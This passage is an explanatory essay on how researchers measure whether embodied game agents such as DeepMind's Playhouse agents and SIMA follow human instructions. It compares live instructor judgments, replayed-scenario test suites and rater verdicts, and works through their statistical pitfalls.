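# How to measure whether embodied game agents follow human intent

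## What does it mean for a game agent to follow intent, and why is that hard to measure?

An embodied game agent is a program that perceives a 3D world, usually as screen images, and acts in it through an avatar. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "collect wood" or "go to your ship", and the agent responds with movements, often using the same keyboard and mouse controls as human players. Google DeepMind has developed such agents since 2020. The early ones worked in a simulated house. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) then introduced SIMA, an agent trained to follow instructions in commercial games such as *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes its successor, which can also talk with the user while it plays. Games appeal to researchers partly as a cheap stand-in for robotics, because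 an agent's mistakes in a game don't damage physical equipment.

An instruction to a game agent expresses only part of what the person wants. Whoever measures the agent has to work out whether the result was what the person wanted, and no rules settle that the way the rules of chess settle who won.

### Learning from recorded players

Most of these agents learn mainly by imitating recorded human play. The basic technique, behavioural cloning, treats imitation as a prediction problem. A recording holds a sequence of observations (images and text) and the action the human took at each moment. The agent assigns a probability to each action it could take next, given everything it has observed so far, and training raises the probability of the actions the humans actually chose. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), DeepMind's researchers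 write the quantity to minimise as

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{K}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

Here $B$ is the number of recordings in a training batch, and $K$ is the length of the stretch under study. For recording $n$, $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything the player had observed up to time $t$, and $a_{n,t}$ is the player's action at time $t$. The probability the agent gives to that action under its current parameters $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$.

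Training starts with imitation because an agent that learns from human approval needs to do something worth approving. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) calculates that if an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand tries, a person has to watch about a thousand attempts before seeing a success. Later agents add reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but human play still makes up most of SIMA 2's training data by volume.

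The formula rewards the agent for acting like the recorded players, who spend much of their time doing nothing. It doesn't measure whether anyone got what they asked for. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out that the formula gives an idle moment the same weight as the single grasp on which the whole task may depend. The training score is therefore a poor measure of intent, though it is easy to compute, and researchers have to watch what the agent does.

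### Setters, solvers and the Playhouse

Many of the recordings come from people playing in pairs. One player, the instructor (called the "setter" in the DeepMind papers), gives an instruction, and the other, the solver, carries it out. In the 2020 version, the instructor saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", walked around to see what was there, and typed their own request. Participants produced 320,144 different instructor utterances from 24 basic prompts and a few modifiers, over 610,608 short episodes. DeepMind tests an agent by putting it in the solver's place and keeping the human instructor.

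To measure whether an agent follows intent, the instruction has to come before the behaviour, so that the agent can fail to carry it out. The SIMA 2 team also collected data from people who played alone and described their actions afterwards. The team notes that these descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent". A description written afterwards can always fit the behaviour, so it can't be used to test whether the player followed an instruction.

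This arrangement also has the weakness that the instructor has little stake in the result. Someone who reads a prompt and then asks for a red object off a shelf does want the agent to fetch it, but has no use for it, and will probably forgive a near miss that would annoy someone who wanted a drink.

Much of the evidence about measurement comes from the Playhouse, a simulated house that DeepMind built in the Unity game engine. It has several adjoining rooms, including a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, and the layout, furniture and objects change from episode to episode. The instructor and the solver each control a virtual robot that can move about, pick things up and type messages. Episodes last five minutes and average about four instructions. Some instructions are simple errands, but others, such as "Bring food to the table so that we can eat", leave the solver to decide most of the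 details.

### Words, intent, behaviour and verdict

For example, an instructor standing at a table in the Playhouse living room might type "set the cup down near me", a request similar to one in DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A white cup is on the shelf beside her, a red one is in the next room, and a lamp stands in the doorway between the two rooms.

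The instruction's wording establishes only that a cup has to end up at rest somewhere near the speaker. "The" suggests one particular cup, but the house has two, and "near" doesn't specify a distance.

Her intent includes more than that. She had been looking at the white cup. She wants it on the table, within reach, and she wants the lamp left standing. She typed none of this, and she may not have thought about the lamp until it fell. Intent here covers what she would object to as well as what she had in mind. You also can't tell from the sentence alone whether she would accept the red cup, because that depends on her. Some requests can be met by only one object. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), for example, deals with robots that must fetch a particular person's belongings from among similar things.

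The agent goes next door, picks up the red cup, bumps the lamp on the way back and knocks it over, then puts the cup on the floor a metre from her feet.

Whether the attempt passes depends on who or what judges it. The instructor may fail it because it is the wrong cup, or pass it because any cup would have done. A stranger watching the recording may well pass it after seeing a cup near a person, while another objects to the lamp. A program that checks for any cup within a metre and a half passes it.

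In a similar case from the 2020 recordings, an instructor who had to ask for something to be lifted looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table, found a blue keyboard beside it and lifted that. DeepMind's researchers presume that the instructor meant the aeroplane, but they still count the episode as a success. Perhaps they judged it by the wording of the instruction rather than the intent. The instructor may also have wanted only to see something lifted, in which case the keyboard was fine, but the recording doesn't show whether that was so.

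The instructor's own verdict has a special standing because nobody else has direct access to what she wanted. But she can miss a lamp falling behind her, press the wrong button, or decide after the fact that she is satisfied. Other judges may apply a different standard. Abi Raad and colleagues told their judges to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. Under that rule, an agent asked for a white cup fails if it picks up a red one and puts it back before bringing the white one, even though the instructor might be perfectly content.

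In the wider theory of AI alignment, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between doing what a person instructs, doing what she intends, and doing what is good for her. It reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against extreme literalness. The tests of game agents measure only whether the agent does what the person intends. If the instructor wants her cup on the very edge of the table, an agent that puts it there has done well, whether or not that is good for her.

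### Why no reward function covers these requests

A reward function is a rule that takes what happened and returns a number. Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in games where such a rule was exact and easy to compute. For the cup, a programmer could try "any cup within one metre of the speaker". That rule passes the red cup when she meant the white one, fails a cup 1.1 metres away that she can easily reach, and ignores the lamp. A programmer can patch each of these faults, but the rule must also handle every phrasing of the request and every acceptable way of fulfilling it, and consider the cup's colour only when it matters. A different request, such as knocking a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolls near the clock, needs a new rule.

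In 2021, DeepMind's researchers called programmed rewards infeasible in the Playhouse for two reasons: the range of possible interactions is vast and unpredictable, and the criteria for satisfaction are often ambiguous or subjective. More programming effort would help with the first problem, but I don't see how it could help with the second, because the missing information is in the instructor's head.

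Intent-following is also hard to measure in commercial games because they do not normally expose their internal state to outside software. Even when a game keeps records, they have no entry for a request like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", an example from Abi Raad and colleagues.

A program can check a narrow request such as "lift the green cube" quite reliably in a research environment, once somebody has decided how high counts as lifted. But no rule works for everything people might ask. The SIMA 2 team instead uses Google's Gemini model to score videos of attempts against the instruction, and somebody then has to check Gemini's scores against human judgments.

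### Clumsiness and misunderstanding

An agent asked to deliver a cup can fail because it misread the request or because it dropped the cup. The DeepMind team describes a failed attempt at the Playhouse instruction "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow", in which the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion. Its movements were purposeful and fairly intricate, but they served the wrong goal. An instruction to hunt a deer in *Valheim*, by contrast, is easy to understand but hard to carry out. The hunter has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, and a deer that bolts is difficult to chase.

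A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish misunderstanding a request from failing to carry it out. Suppose two agents each get 100 requests for a cup. Agent A goes to the right cup 95 times but drops it 35 times. Agent B goes to the right cup 62 times and drops it twice. Both deliver 60 cups. Giving agent A a perfect grip would raise its score to 95 without changing how well it understands requests. The difference between the two failures may not matter much to the instructor, who has no cup either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the score to judge how well an agent understands intent.

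Researchers who work on robot arms have gone further in separating the two. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) records whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any point, whether it grasped that object, and whether it finished the task. "Intention" there means the robot's apparent choice of target, not the instructor's intent. Proximity is a rough sign of that choice, since an arm that passes over the right object on its way to the wrong one gets credit. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie et al., 2026) divides each task into stages and scores choosing what the instruction specified separately from physically carrying it out. It argues that checking only the final state can penalize a robot for a small slip after a correct choice, and can reward one that reached the right end by the wrong steps. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) lets the model move objects directly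 in simulation, without an arm, so the results depend mostly on the quality of the model's decisions.

Tests of game agents mostly still return a single verdict per attempt.

### Four ways to get a verdict

The main methods differ in who judges, when, and against what. In live evaluation, the person who gave the instruction judges the agent against what they wanted, either during play or right after. In a replayed-scenario test, the agent takes over a recorded interaction, and a rater who never gave the instruction watches a video of this and judges it against the recorded request. In a pairwise rating, a rater picks the better of two agents' attempts at the same task, and a formula turns many such choices into a score for each agent. A scripted detector is a program that checks the running game against a condition a researcher wrote in advance. A model judge is a trained model that takes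 the rater's place.

Apart from pairwise rating, these methods usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that the judge passes. If an agent passes 60 attempts out of 100, its success rate $p$ is 0.60. Another 100 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that chance variation:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

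The standard error is about five percentage points. A common rule of thumb takes two standard errors on either side of the observed 60% pass rate, which puts the agent's underlying rate between 50% and 70%. Another agent that passed 66 out of 100 attempts might be no better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. In its replayed-scenario test, DeepMind let each agent try every scenario ten times, for 1,600 attempts in all. Attempts at the same request tend to be similar, so these provide less information about how the agent would handle new requests than attempts at 1,600 different requests would. And if a judge makes the same mistake every time, more attempts will shrink the standard error without correcting the mistake.

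Any method should be tested on both whether its verdict on each attempt matches the instructor's and whether it ranks agents in the order that instructors would. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. A judge who is equally harsh on every agent gets many individual verdicts wrong but may still rank the agents correctly. Conversely, suppose instructors pass 70 of agent A's 100 attempts and 68 of agent B's. A second judge agrees with them on everything except five of B's failures, which look convincing on video and which the judge passes. That judge matches the instructors on 195 of 200 attempts but ranks B first, with 73 passes to A's 70.

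## What does live evaluation by the instructor measure?

Researchers who build embodied game agents tend to trust live evaluation more than any other method. DeepMind's Playhouse tests are an example of live evaluation.

### A session in the Playhouse

The agent takes the solver's place, and the instructor works from a prompt, as in the recorded games. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 15 prompts for tasks and 10 for questions, along with modifiers that restrict the wording. One modifier is to use words like "not" and "isn't", and another bans "bed", "door" and "window".

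The instructor types a request and watches the agent attempt it. The agent can type back, and she can answer. Afterward, she records whether the attempt succeeded, yes or no, and gives the next request. A five-minute session covers about 3.5 requests on average. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that each agent is usually tested in about 2,200 sessions, so a typical score is based on roughly 7,700 yes-or-no judgments. The researchers also had people take the agent's place to measure how often instructors mark a human's attempt as successful.

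The instructors ask the agent for the sort of thing they would ask of another person, and they don't try to make it fail. The score therefore measures ordinary cooperation and is little evidence of how the agent would handle someone looking for its weak points.

A test with live play doesn't always include live judging. In DeepMind's 2020 experiments, people instructed the agents in real time, but other people judged the recordings afterwards. From 2021, the instructors themselves judged the agents.

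### Why researchers treat it as the reference

The main reason to have the instructor judge the agent is that only she knows what she wanted. DeepMind's blog post *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example "Put the ball close to the box". A stranger has to guess whether putting the ball inside the box would count, but the instructor doesn't.

The instructor can also clear up a misunderstanding during the interaction. If she asks for "the ball" and the agent types back "The white or the red one?", she can answer. DeepMind's 2021 agent sometimes asked clarifying questions, and an agent that asks a good one serves the instructor's intent better than one that guesses. Some requests need a second player. For example, one of the prompts has the agent hand over an object, which the instructor then holds.

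However, the instructor has a worse view of the action than a rater does. Raters in DeepMind's studies watch from the agent's point of view and can rewind. The instructor sees the action only once, from her own avatar's point of view, and can miss what the agent does in another room.

DeepMind's researchers call live evaluation a "gold standard" and judge cheaper methods by how closely they agree with it. Any flaw in the live scores therefore affects how the other methods are judged. When a cheaper method disagrees with live evaluation, the cheaper method may be right.

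### The 2022 result

The best-known live score belongs to an agent that DeepMind first trained to imitate people and then improved through reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model of human feedback. Instructors passed it in 89% of interactions. The researchers report this as 92% or 93% of the human rate, which implies that human solvers passed about 96% of the time. The agent therefore failed 11% of the time, nearly three times the human failure rate of about 4%.

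A year earlier, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* had reported a live success rate of just over 70% for an agent trained by imitation alone, or about 75% of the human rate. (The abstract gives the agent's success rate as 75%, which seems to be a loose version of the same result.) The rise from 70% to 89% compares two separate rounds of testing, so it is weaker evidence than the 2022 round itself, in which an imitation-only agent of the same basic design again did significantly worse.

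The newer agent, trained with reinforcement learning, was also faster. DeepMind timed each task from the instruction until the instructor judged it complete, and plotted the share of requests each agent had completed over time. The newer agent's share was higher, most clearly on physical tasks. This curve rises with reliability as well as speed, so it doesn't isolate how much faster the newer agent was on requests that both agents could complete. The times also include however long the instructor took to notice that the task was done.

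With 7,700 independent verdicts, a success rate of 89% would have a standard error of less than half a percentage point, so chance variation is a minor concern. The instructors' choice of what to ask creates larger problems.

### Easier requests for weaker agents

Instructors differ in what they request and how strictly they judge it, and the same person's scores vary between sessions. Much of this variation averages out over hundreds of participants, but a shift that depends on the agent doesn't. DeepMind's researchers noticed that people give "somewhat easier instructions" to less competent agents, usually without planning to. For example, few people will ask an agent to build a tower after watching it fail to stack two boxes. The researchers don't report how large the shift was.

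In *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions*, Suhr, Yan and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier live test in CerealBar, a card game they built in a 3D world. A leader and a follower walk over cards to select them, and they score a point when the selected cards form a set of three with different colours, shapes and counts. The leader sees the whole map and types instructions. A human follower sees only what is ahead but can take more steps per turn, so the leader needs the follower's help.

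A human leader paired with the agent scored 6.2 points on average, compared with 12.7 for two people. Leaders also wrote shorter instructions to the agent, averaging 8.5 tokens (roughly, words) compared with 12.3 for human followers, and used a smaller vocabulary. Shorter instructions aren't always easier, since a leader may have split one task into two. But leaders could also do the awkward tasks themselves, and a success rate per instruction would leave those tasks out.

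CerealBar's points have an advantage here over a yes-or-no verdict. A leader who goes easy on the agent by asking for less tends to collect fewer cards, and the leader wants the cards. But the points measure the pair's performance, so a clever leader can make up for a poor follower. The total also doesn't show whether the follower carried out any particular instruction as the leader meant.

In the Playhouse, going easy on the agent costs the instructor nothing. An invented example shows what that can do to a comparison. Suppose that a strong agent and a weak agent face a mixture of easy and hard requests, and that instructors make most of the weak agent's requests easy because they can see it struggling. If $e$ is the share of easy requests, the live score is

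$$S = e\,p_{\text{easy}} + (1-e)\,p_{\text{hard}}$$

where $p_{\text{easy}}$ and $p_{\text{hard}}$ are the agent's success rates on the two kinds.

| Invented agent | Success on easy requests | Success on hard requests | Share of easy requests | Live score | Score on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 75% | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Weak | 90% | 60% | 80% | 84% | 75% |

The live scores differ by one point, but they would differ by ten if both agents received the same mix of easy and hard requests. If instructors gave the weak agent easy requests five times out of six, the two agents would tie. With an even larger share of easy requests, the weak agent would score higher, and running more sessions wouldn't correct for the difference in requests.

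Dividing by the human rate corrects for strict instructors and impossible requests only if people make the same requests of human solvers and agents. If they make harder requests of humans, as the CerealBar leaders may have done, the human rate drops and the agent looks closer to human performance than it is.

Live evaluation can also miss a difference between two good agents, because ordinary requests can be too easy to reveal it. In 2022 DeepMind compared an agent that had practised on requests replayed from human recordings with one that had practised on requests from a model imitating human instructors. The two scored about the same in live evaluation. The agent trained on the model's requests did significantly worse on recorded scenarios from sessions in which people had set out to challenge an agent, but the difference disappeared on an older set of easier scenarios.

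### Making live comparisons fairer

The Playhouse prompts keep the kind of request the same across agents, but the instructor fills in the details and has considerable room to make the task easier. An instructor who has to ask for one object on top of another can choose a book and a bed, or a harder pair such as a ball and a narrow shelf.

Another remedy is blind assignment, in which software pairs instructors with agents at random and doesn't reveal which agent is which. This prevents excitement about a new model from influencing the verdicts, and it keeps the strictest judges from all being assigned to the same agent. Instructors can still see how competent an agent is, within seconds if it walks into a wall. Only the first request in each session comes before the instructor has seen the agent act. A cautious analyst could compare agents on first requests alone, but this would discard about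 70% of the verdicts. Instructors could instead write all their requests in advance, but the third might make no sense if the agent has rearranged the house while attempting the first two.

Researchers can also adjust for difficulty afterward by sorting the requests into classes, computing each agent's success rate within each class, and combining the rates using the same weights for every agent. In the invented example, this recovers the true scores of 85% and 75%. The person sorting the requests shouldn't know how the attempts turned out, because a request tends to look harder once an agent has failed it. The adjustment also misses differences in difficulty within a class. If the weak agent mostly gets the easier of the "hard" requests, it will still look better than it should.

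Measuring change over time requires a different control, such as the one Suhr and Artzi (2022) used in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*. They returned to CerealBar with an agent that learned from its users. Leaders pressed a button for good or bad while the follower moved, and the researchers retrained the agent after each round of games. Over 11 rounds, its accuracy in carrying out instructions rose by 15.4 percentage points. The users had also been learning, which might have improved the results of any agent, so the researchers ran a further comparison of the first and last agents to estimate how much of the gain came from the users. They found that the agent had improved by more than user adaptation could explain.

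The same control would suit Playhouse tests. If researchers keep one old agent in the pool, unchanged, and its score rises over several months, the instructors or their requests have changed.

To measure CerealBar's accuracy, the researchers had crowdworkers watch replays of a sample of completed instructions and judge whether the follower had carried them out. They counted every instruction that the leader had cut short as a failure. They didn't use the leaders' own button presses for this, which were optional and made under time pressure. In a hand-checked sample, about 7% of the rewards that the researchers derived from those presses were wrong. Live feedback like this is better suited to training, which can tolerate some noise, than to a final score.

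### Agents too slow to test

Live evaluation works only if the agent can run in real time. The Playhouse runs at 30 steps a second, and many of DeepMind's agents ran at only about half that speed. The largest agent in the 2022 evaluation study, with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), was too slow for live testing, although it was the team's best agent on recorded scenarios.

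So the reference method produced no score for the agent that the researchers most wanted to assess. Slower agents that were tested live may also have scored lower because of their speed, since an instructor who waits 40 seconds for a cup may judge the result more harshly than one who waits 20. It is reasonable to care about speed in a companion, but a live score combines speed with understanding, so a faster computer could raise an agent's score without improving its understanding.

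Agents must still act in real time, as they did in the Playhouse. *SIMA 2* builds its agent on Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini, because a slower model couldn't keep up with the game. In some demonstrations, the larger Gemini Pro also periodically reviewed recent video and sent instructions to the faster agent.

### Does the verdict match the original intent?

The instructor forms her intent before the agent moves and judges the result after it stops. In between, she sees one particular outcome, which can change what she wants.

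Some changes are harmless. An instructor who had the white cup in mind may find, when the agent brings the red one, that she doesn't care. The agent has then succeeded if the purpose is to please people, but if the purpose is to find out whether it understood the request, it may only have been lucky. Other changes are closer to excuses. She may blame her own wording, because she typed only "the cup", and pass an attempt she would have rejected in advance. Or she may have forgotten which cup she was looking at. Her standards can also become stricter, so that after an hour with a good agent, a clumsy placement that once seemed fine may annoy her.

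DeepMind's procedure records the instructor's request and verdict, but not what the instructor had in mind beforehand, so the 89% figure measures satisfaction afterwards. For most Playhouse requests, satisfaction probably matches the original intent, because a task like lifting a toy boat leaves little room for partial success. The two are most likely to differ on loosely worded requests, which are the ones that make intent hard to measure.

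A researcher could test this directly. Before the agent moves, the instructor would privately mark the object she means and note anything that would count as failure. Afterwards she would say whether the agent did what she had meant and whether she is content with the result. The gap between the two answers would show how often people revise. Writing the notes would somewhat change what is being measured, because the instructor would think of conditions she didn't have before. Even so, a few hundred such sessions would help establish how far the reference standard can be trusted on vague requests.

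### Live play in other games

SIMA 2, which DeepMind described in December 2025, got most of its scores from automatic checks and from raters watching video. The team also gave it live instructions in *The Gunk*, a story-driven adventure game that it had never seen in training, in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, as far as a checkpoint at a campsite. It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped gaps and cleared two areas of gunk. It inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down the left mouse button. The team stopped at the checkpoint and thinks the agent could probably have gone further.

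This is good evidence that the agent can act on live instructions in an unfamiliar game. It would be hard to get that far by habit, because the suction tool and much of the terrain were new to it. But a demonstration has no success rate, and the team doesn't report how many instructions the person typed or how many had to be repeated. The person steering presumably also knew the agent well and could phrase requests to suit it, which is a stronger form of the CerealBar leaders' adaptation. The human also supplied the plan, so getting to the campsite shows what the pair could do together, and a patient guide might get a much weaker agent there too.

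Logging every instruction, the guide's verdict on each, and the number of retries would make the same session a measurement. Several guides who had never used the agent could then work through the same stretch of the game, some instructing SIMA 2 and others instructing a human player.

Researchers who study game companions recruit ordinary players, but they usually ask about the whole experience. *Talking-to-Build* (2025) compared building in *Minecraft* through a language model with building through traditional typed commands. It measured performance in the game separately from how usable players found the interface, and examined how the two were related. Separate measurements would also be useful for embodied agents, because a player can enjoy a companion that gets things wrong, or tire of one that obeys perfectly but needs every step explained.

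*What Can I Do for You* (2026) tested a companion driven by a language model in a virtual-reality puzzle game, with several fixed levels of help. Players differed in how much help they wanted. Several said the puzzle was easy enough to solve alone, which may have made the companion's strategic advice seem less valuable than it would in a harder game. The stakes were low in the Playhouse too, but here players had a goal of their own. The researchers point out that a scripted companion could have carried out the same commands, so their results can't show how much the language model contributed. To measure that, they would have to compare it with a scripted companion.

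## How do replayed scenarios turn live requests into a repeatable test?

Live evaluation lets instructors choose their own requests, so a weak agent can end up with an easier test than a strong one. In a replayed-scenario test, researchers instead take a request that one person made of another in a recorded session, rebuild the room as it was at that moment, and have an agent replace the solver, the person who was asked. Every agent gets the same words in the same surroundings, and raters later judge videos of the attempts.

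### The instructor as a recording

DeepMind first tried this in 2020, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. The researchers replayed all of the human instructor's movements and typing from episodes kept out of training, while the agent acted as solver. Raters skipped back and forth through each recording, marked it as a success or a failure, and, for successes, marked the moment of success. This was quick enough to give the team roughly 10,000 judged episodes per agent.

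A recorded instructor can't react to the agent. She repeats her original movements and may knock away a toy that the agent is about to pick up. The researchers say this affected a very small fraction of episodes and could only lower an agent's score. Raters judged recordings of both replayed and live episodes, and the researchers' best agent passed 57.0% of the replayed ones and 59.0% of the live ones. The researchers suggest that live instructors may have stayed out of the agent's way. But the live instructors also made up new requests, and slightly easier requests would explain the two-point gap equally well.

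A recorded instructor can't cooperate on a task either, so the team left out two of its prompts, "hand me" and "do two things in a row". In a replay of the second prompt, the follow-up request would have arrived at its original time, whether or not the agent had finished the first task.

### The Standardised Test Suite

In 2022, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* turned the idea into the Standardised Test Suite (STS), a fixed test for the Playhouse. The researchers went through a month of recorded sessions between pairs of people and picked ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting something or answering a yes-or-no question. They could find some categories by filtering for the prompts that the instructors had received, but others took more searching. Within each category, they used their intuition to choose scenarios of varying difficulty, which might come from the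 wording, the objects or the layout of the room. They included easy scenarios so that the test could distinguish between weak agents, which might all fail the harder ones.

Picking scenarios by hand makes the score depend partly on the researchers' taste. They acknowledge that a category that is rare in live sessions can make the score differ from live results. A random sample would reflect ordinary use more closely, but it might contain thirty requests to lift something and only one to build a tower.

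Each scenario begins with a stretch of context, during which the software feeds the agent the recorded images and text and forces it to take the human solver's actions. Because the agent has a memory, this gives it a history of having visited the same rooms as the human. At the takeover point, the forcing stops and the agent chooses its own actions for a fixed length of time, called the continuation.

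The choice of takeover point affects what the scenario tests. If one player asked the other to take a ball from a shelf, the agent could take over when the instruction arrives, or later, when the player who was asked has walked up to the shelf. The later point is useful for testing the grasp alone, but it is a weaker test of intent because the replay has already taken the agent to the right piece of furniture.

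The agent then continues each scenario ten times, which gives 1,600 continuations per agent across the 160 scenarios. The continuations differ mostly because the agent chooses its actions at random, according to the probabilities it computes, and slightly because the Playhouse's physics varies between runs.

A rater watches each video and marks only the first success or failure, whichever comes sooner. An agent therefore passes if it sets the cup on the table and then knocks it off, but it may fail if it grabs the wrong cup and then swaps it for the right one, because the rater may count the grab as a failure. An instructor who cares about having her cup at the end would probably reverse both judgments. An agent's score is the share of its continuations that pass. These scores rank agents much as live evaluation does, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

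### Recognising a purposeful failure

For the instruction "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow", a rater has to check that the agent used the pillow to touch the candle to the right of the yellow one. One agent picked up the pillow in front of the table and touched the correct candle with it, much as the human solver had done. In the failed attempt described earlier, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion.

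The agent looks competent in this failure, and the yellow candle and the cushion both seem to match words in the instruction, but both are the wrong objects. A rater who only watched for a candle to touch something soft would pass it. To catch the mistake, the rater has to identify the object the agent is holding and the object it touches, and compare each with the instruction.

DeepMind's researchers conclude that the agent understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not the instruction as a whole. A single video is weak evidence for that, but the other nine continuations can help test it. If the agent went for the yellow candle in eight of the ten, it would be consistently misreading the instruction. If it picked up something different each time, it would probably be guessing.

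### What a fixed set of scenarios adds

Because the requests are recorded, researchers can compare an old agent with a new one months later and know that neither was given easier requests, although the raters may change.

Scores for each category show differences in ability that an overall score hides. DeepMind tested an agent that received no images. It did reasonably well on questions, presumably because it had learned which answers were common and because many questions had only two possible answers, but it failed almost completely at instructions to move things. Averaging the two scores would have made the agent look mediocre at both. The category scores also showed that most of the team's agents were bad at arranging objects, while the best one was very good at yes-or-no questions.

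Repeated attempts at the same scenario show how consistently an agent succeeds. Live evaluation can't easily measure this, because an instructor rarely makes exactly the same request twice in the same room. Suppose two agents both score 50%. One passes half of the scenarios every time and always fails the rest, while the other passes every scenario about half the time. The first probably lacks certain skills or misreads certain words, while the second seems to have the skills but can't be relied on. DeepMind found that its better agents tended to succeed more consistently. It also used the pass rates to judge difficulty, treating a scenario as hard if even good agents seldom completed it.

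The continuations run offline, so a slow agent can take as long as it needs for each step. This let DeepMind score the large agent it couldn't test live. Such a score describes how the agent would behave if it were fast enough to use.

Because the suite is easy to run, researchers also risk tuning their agents to it. DeepMind evaluated more than 500 agents on the suite and reported a 24% increase in the score. None of the scenarios were in the training data, but researchers who repeatedly keep whichever design does best on the same 160 requests will gradually favour designs that suit those requests. Only new scenarios can show how much of the gain came from this selection. The team planned to add scenarios in numbered versions and keep scoring agents on the older versions, which would allow that comparison. New versions also help when scores stall. An agent might climb from 40% to 60% by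 mastering the easy and medium scenarios, then stop because the rest are far harder.

### A suite of harder requests

Later in 2022, DeepMind built a second suite for *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This time the researchers picked 162 scenarios at random from sessions between people and agents, in which they had told the instructors to make requests the agent would struggle with. They again ran ten continuations of each scenario.

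Some instructions describe an object without naming it. "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom" requires the agent to work out what kind of object flies, and "Place the siting object on table in this room" presumably refers to a chair. Others require arranging objects in a shape, such as four books in a square. A few, such as "Where is the bed?", aren't obviously hard.

A score on this suite measures how often the agent handles requests that people expected it to fail, so it isn't directly comparable to a score on the original scenarios. An agent that scores 60% here may be better than one that scores 80% there. The score doesn't predict how often an ordinary user would be satisfied unless we also know how often users make such requests. But the suite can distinguish between good agents when ordinary requests no longer do. The two agents that tied in live evaluation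 and on the original scenarios received different scores on this suite.

The instructors were also trying to defeat one kind of agent, trained by imitation, and people who play against an agent for a while learn its weaknesses. A later agent may have different weaknesses, but the requests would still be designed around the old ones. A suite of hard requests therefore needs replacing more often than a suite of ordinary ones.

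Researchers can narrow a suite to one kind of task as well as make it harder. DeepMind made a separate suite for building towers and used it to track an agent through two rounds of retraining. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people did.

### What the recording can't supply

After the takeover point, the instructor in the STS stands still and says nothing. In 2020 DeepMind had let the recording continue, but the recorded actions were unlikely to make sense alongside a solver who was doing something new. With a silent instructor, an agent that asks which ball the instructor means loses time and gets no answer, while one that guesses has a fair chance of passing. If developers choose between agents on this score alone, they will tend to select the ones that don't ask.

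The instructor also can't say "no, the other one", so the test doesn't measure whether an agent accepts correction. Objects can't be passed between the agent and the instructor either, but at least seven of the 162 harder instructions ask the agent to hand something over, including a pear, a hair dryer and a teddy. The agent can carry the pear to a motionless avatar, and the rater has to decide whether that is enough.

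DeepMind suggests splitting a longer conversation into several scenarios, one for each turn, to test whether the agent's next reply or action makes sense given what has happened so far. But each scenario starts from a history that a competent human produced, so the agent never has to deal with confusion it caused earlier. The researchers doubt that the results would realistically show how the agent would perform in a full conversation.

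The person who made the request is also no longer there, so a rater has to infer what she wanted from her typed words and the video. Even the candle instruction is ambiguous, since "with pillow" could describe the yellow candle instead of the tool. "Stand far from me" doesn't specify a distance. The avatar can move, carry objects and type, but it has no obvious way to follow "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room." The instructor may have wanted the fruit gone, or she may have wanted to see whether the agent would object. Raters can agree on a convention for such cases and apply it to every agent, which makes the comparison fair, but the convention may not match what she wanted.

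Instructors could partly remedy this by writing down what they mean at the time of recording. They could take such notes in live evaluation too, but notes for a replayed scenario would apply to every agent that runs it, not just to one attempt.

Finally, the software has to restore the world to exactly the state it was in at the takeover point. DeepMind says that building and maintaining this for the Playhouse took significant engineering effort, and that it is probably intractable outside simulation. Commercial games rarely offer anything comparable. A save file may restore a player's inventory and location but not every creature and moving object. Even with full control of the software, it is hard to prove that a restore is exact. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to use ordinary computer programs, saves the memory of the whole running environment and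 starts several attempts from the same snapshot. It checks that screenshots and task scores match before and after restoring, but warns that this doesn't prove the two states are equivalent.

Another limit of the STS is that DeepMind didn't release the environment, the recordings or the rating tools, so outsiders can copy the method but can't rerun the test.

### Why 1,600 continuations are not 1,600 trials

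At a success rate of 70%, the usual formula gives 1,600 independent trials a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1600}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. But the continuations come from only 160 requests, and repeated attempts at one request tend to turn out alike.

The within-scenario correlation, $\rho$, expresses how alike repeated attempts are. It is 0 if two attempts at one scenario are no more alike than attempts at two different scenarios, and 1 if all attempts at a scenario always come out the same. With $n$ continuations in total and $m$ for each scenario, the effective number of independent trials is

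$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.5. This is an assumption, chosen to lie halfway between the extremes. Then

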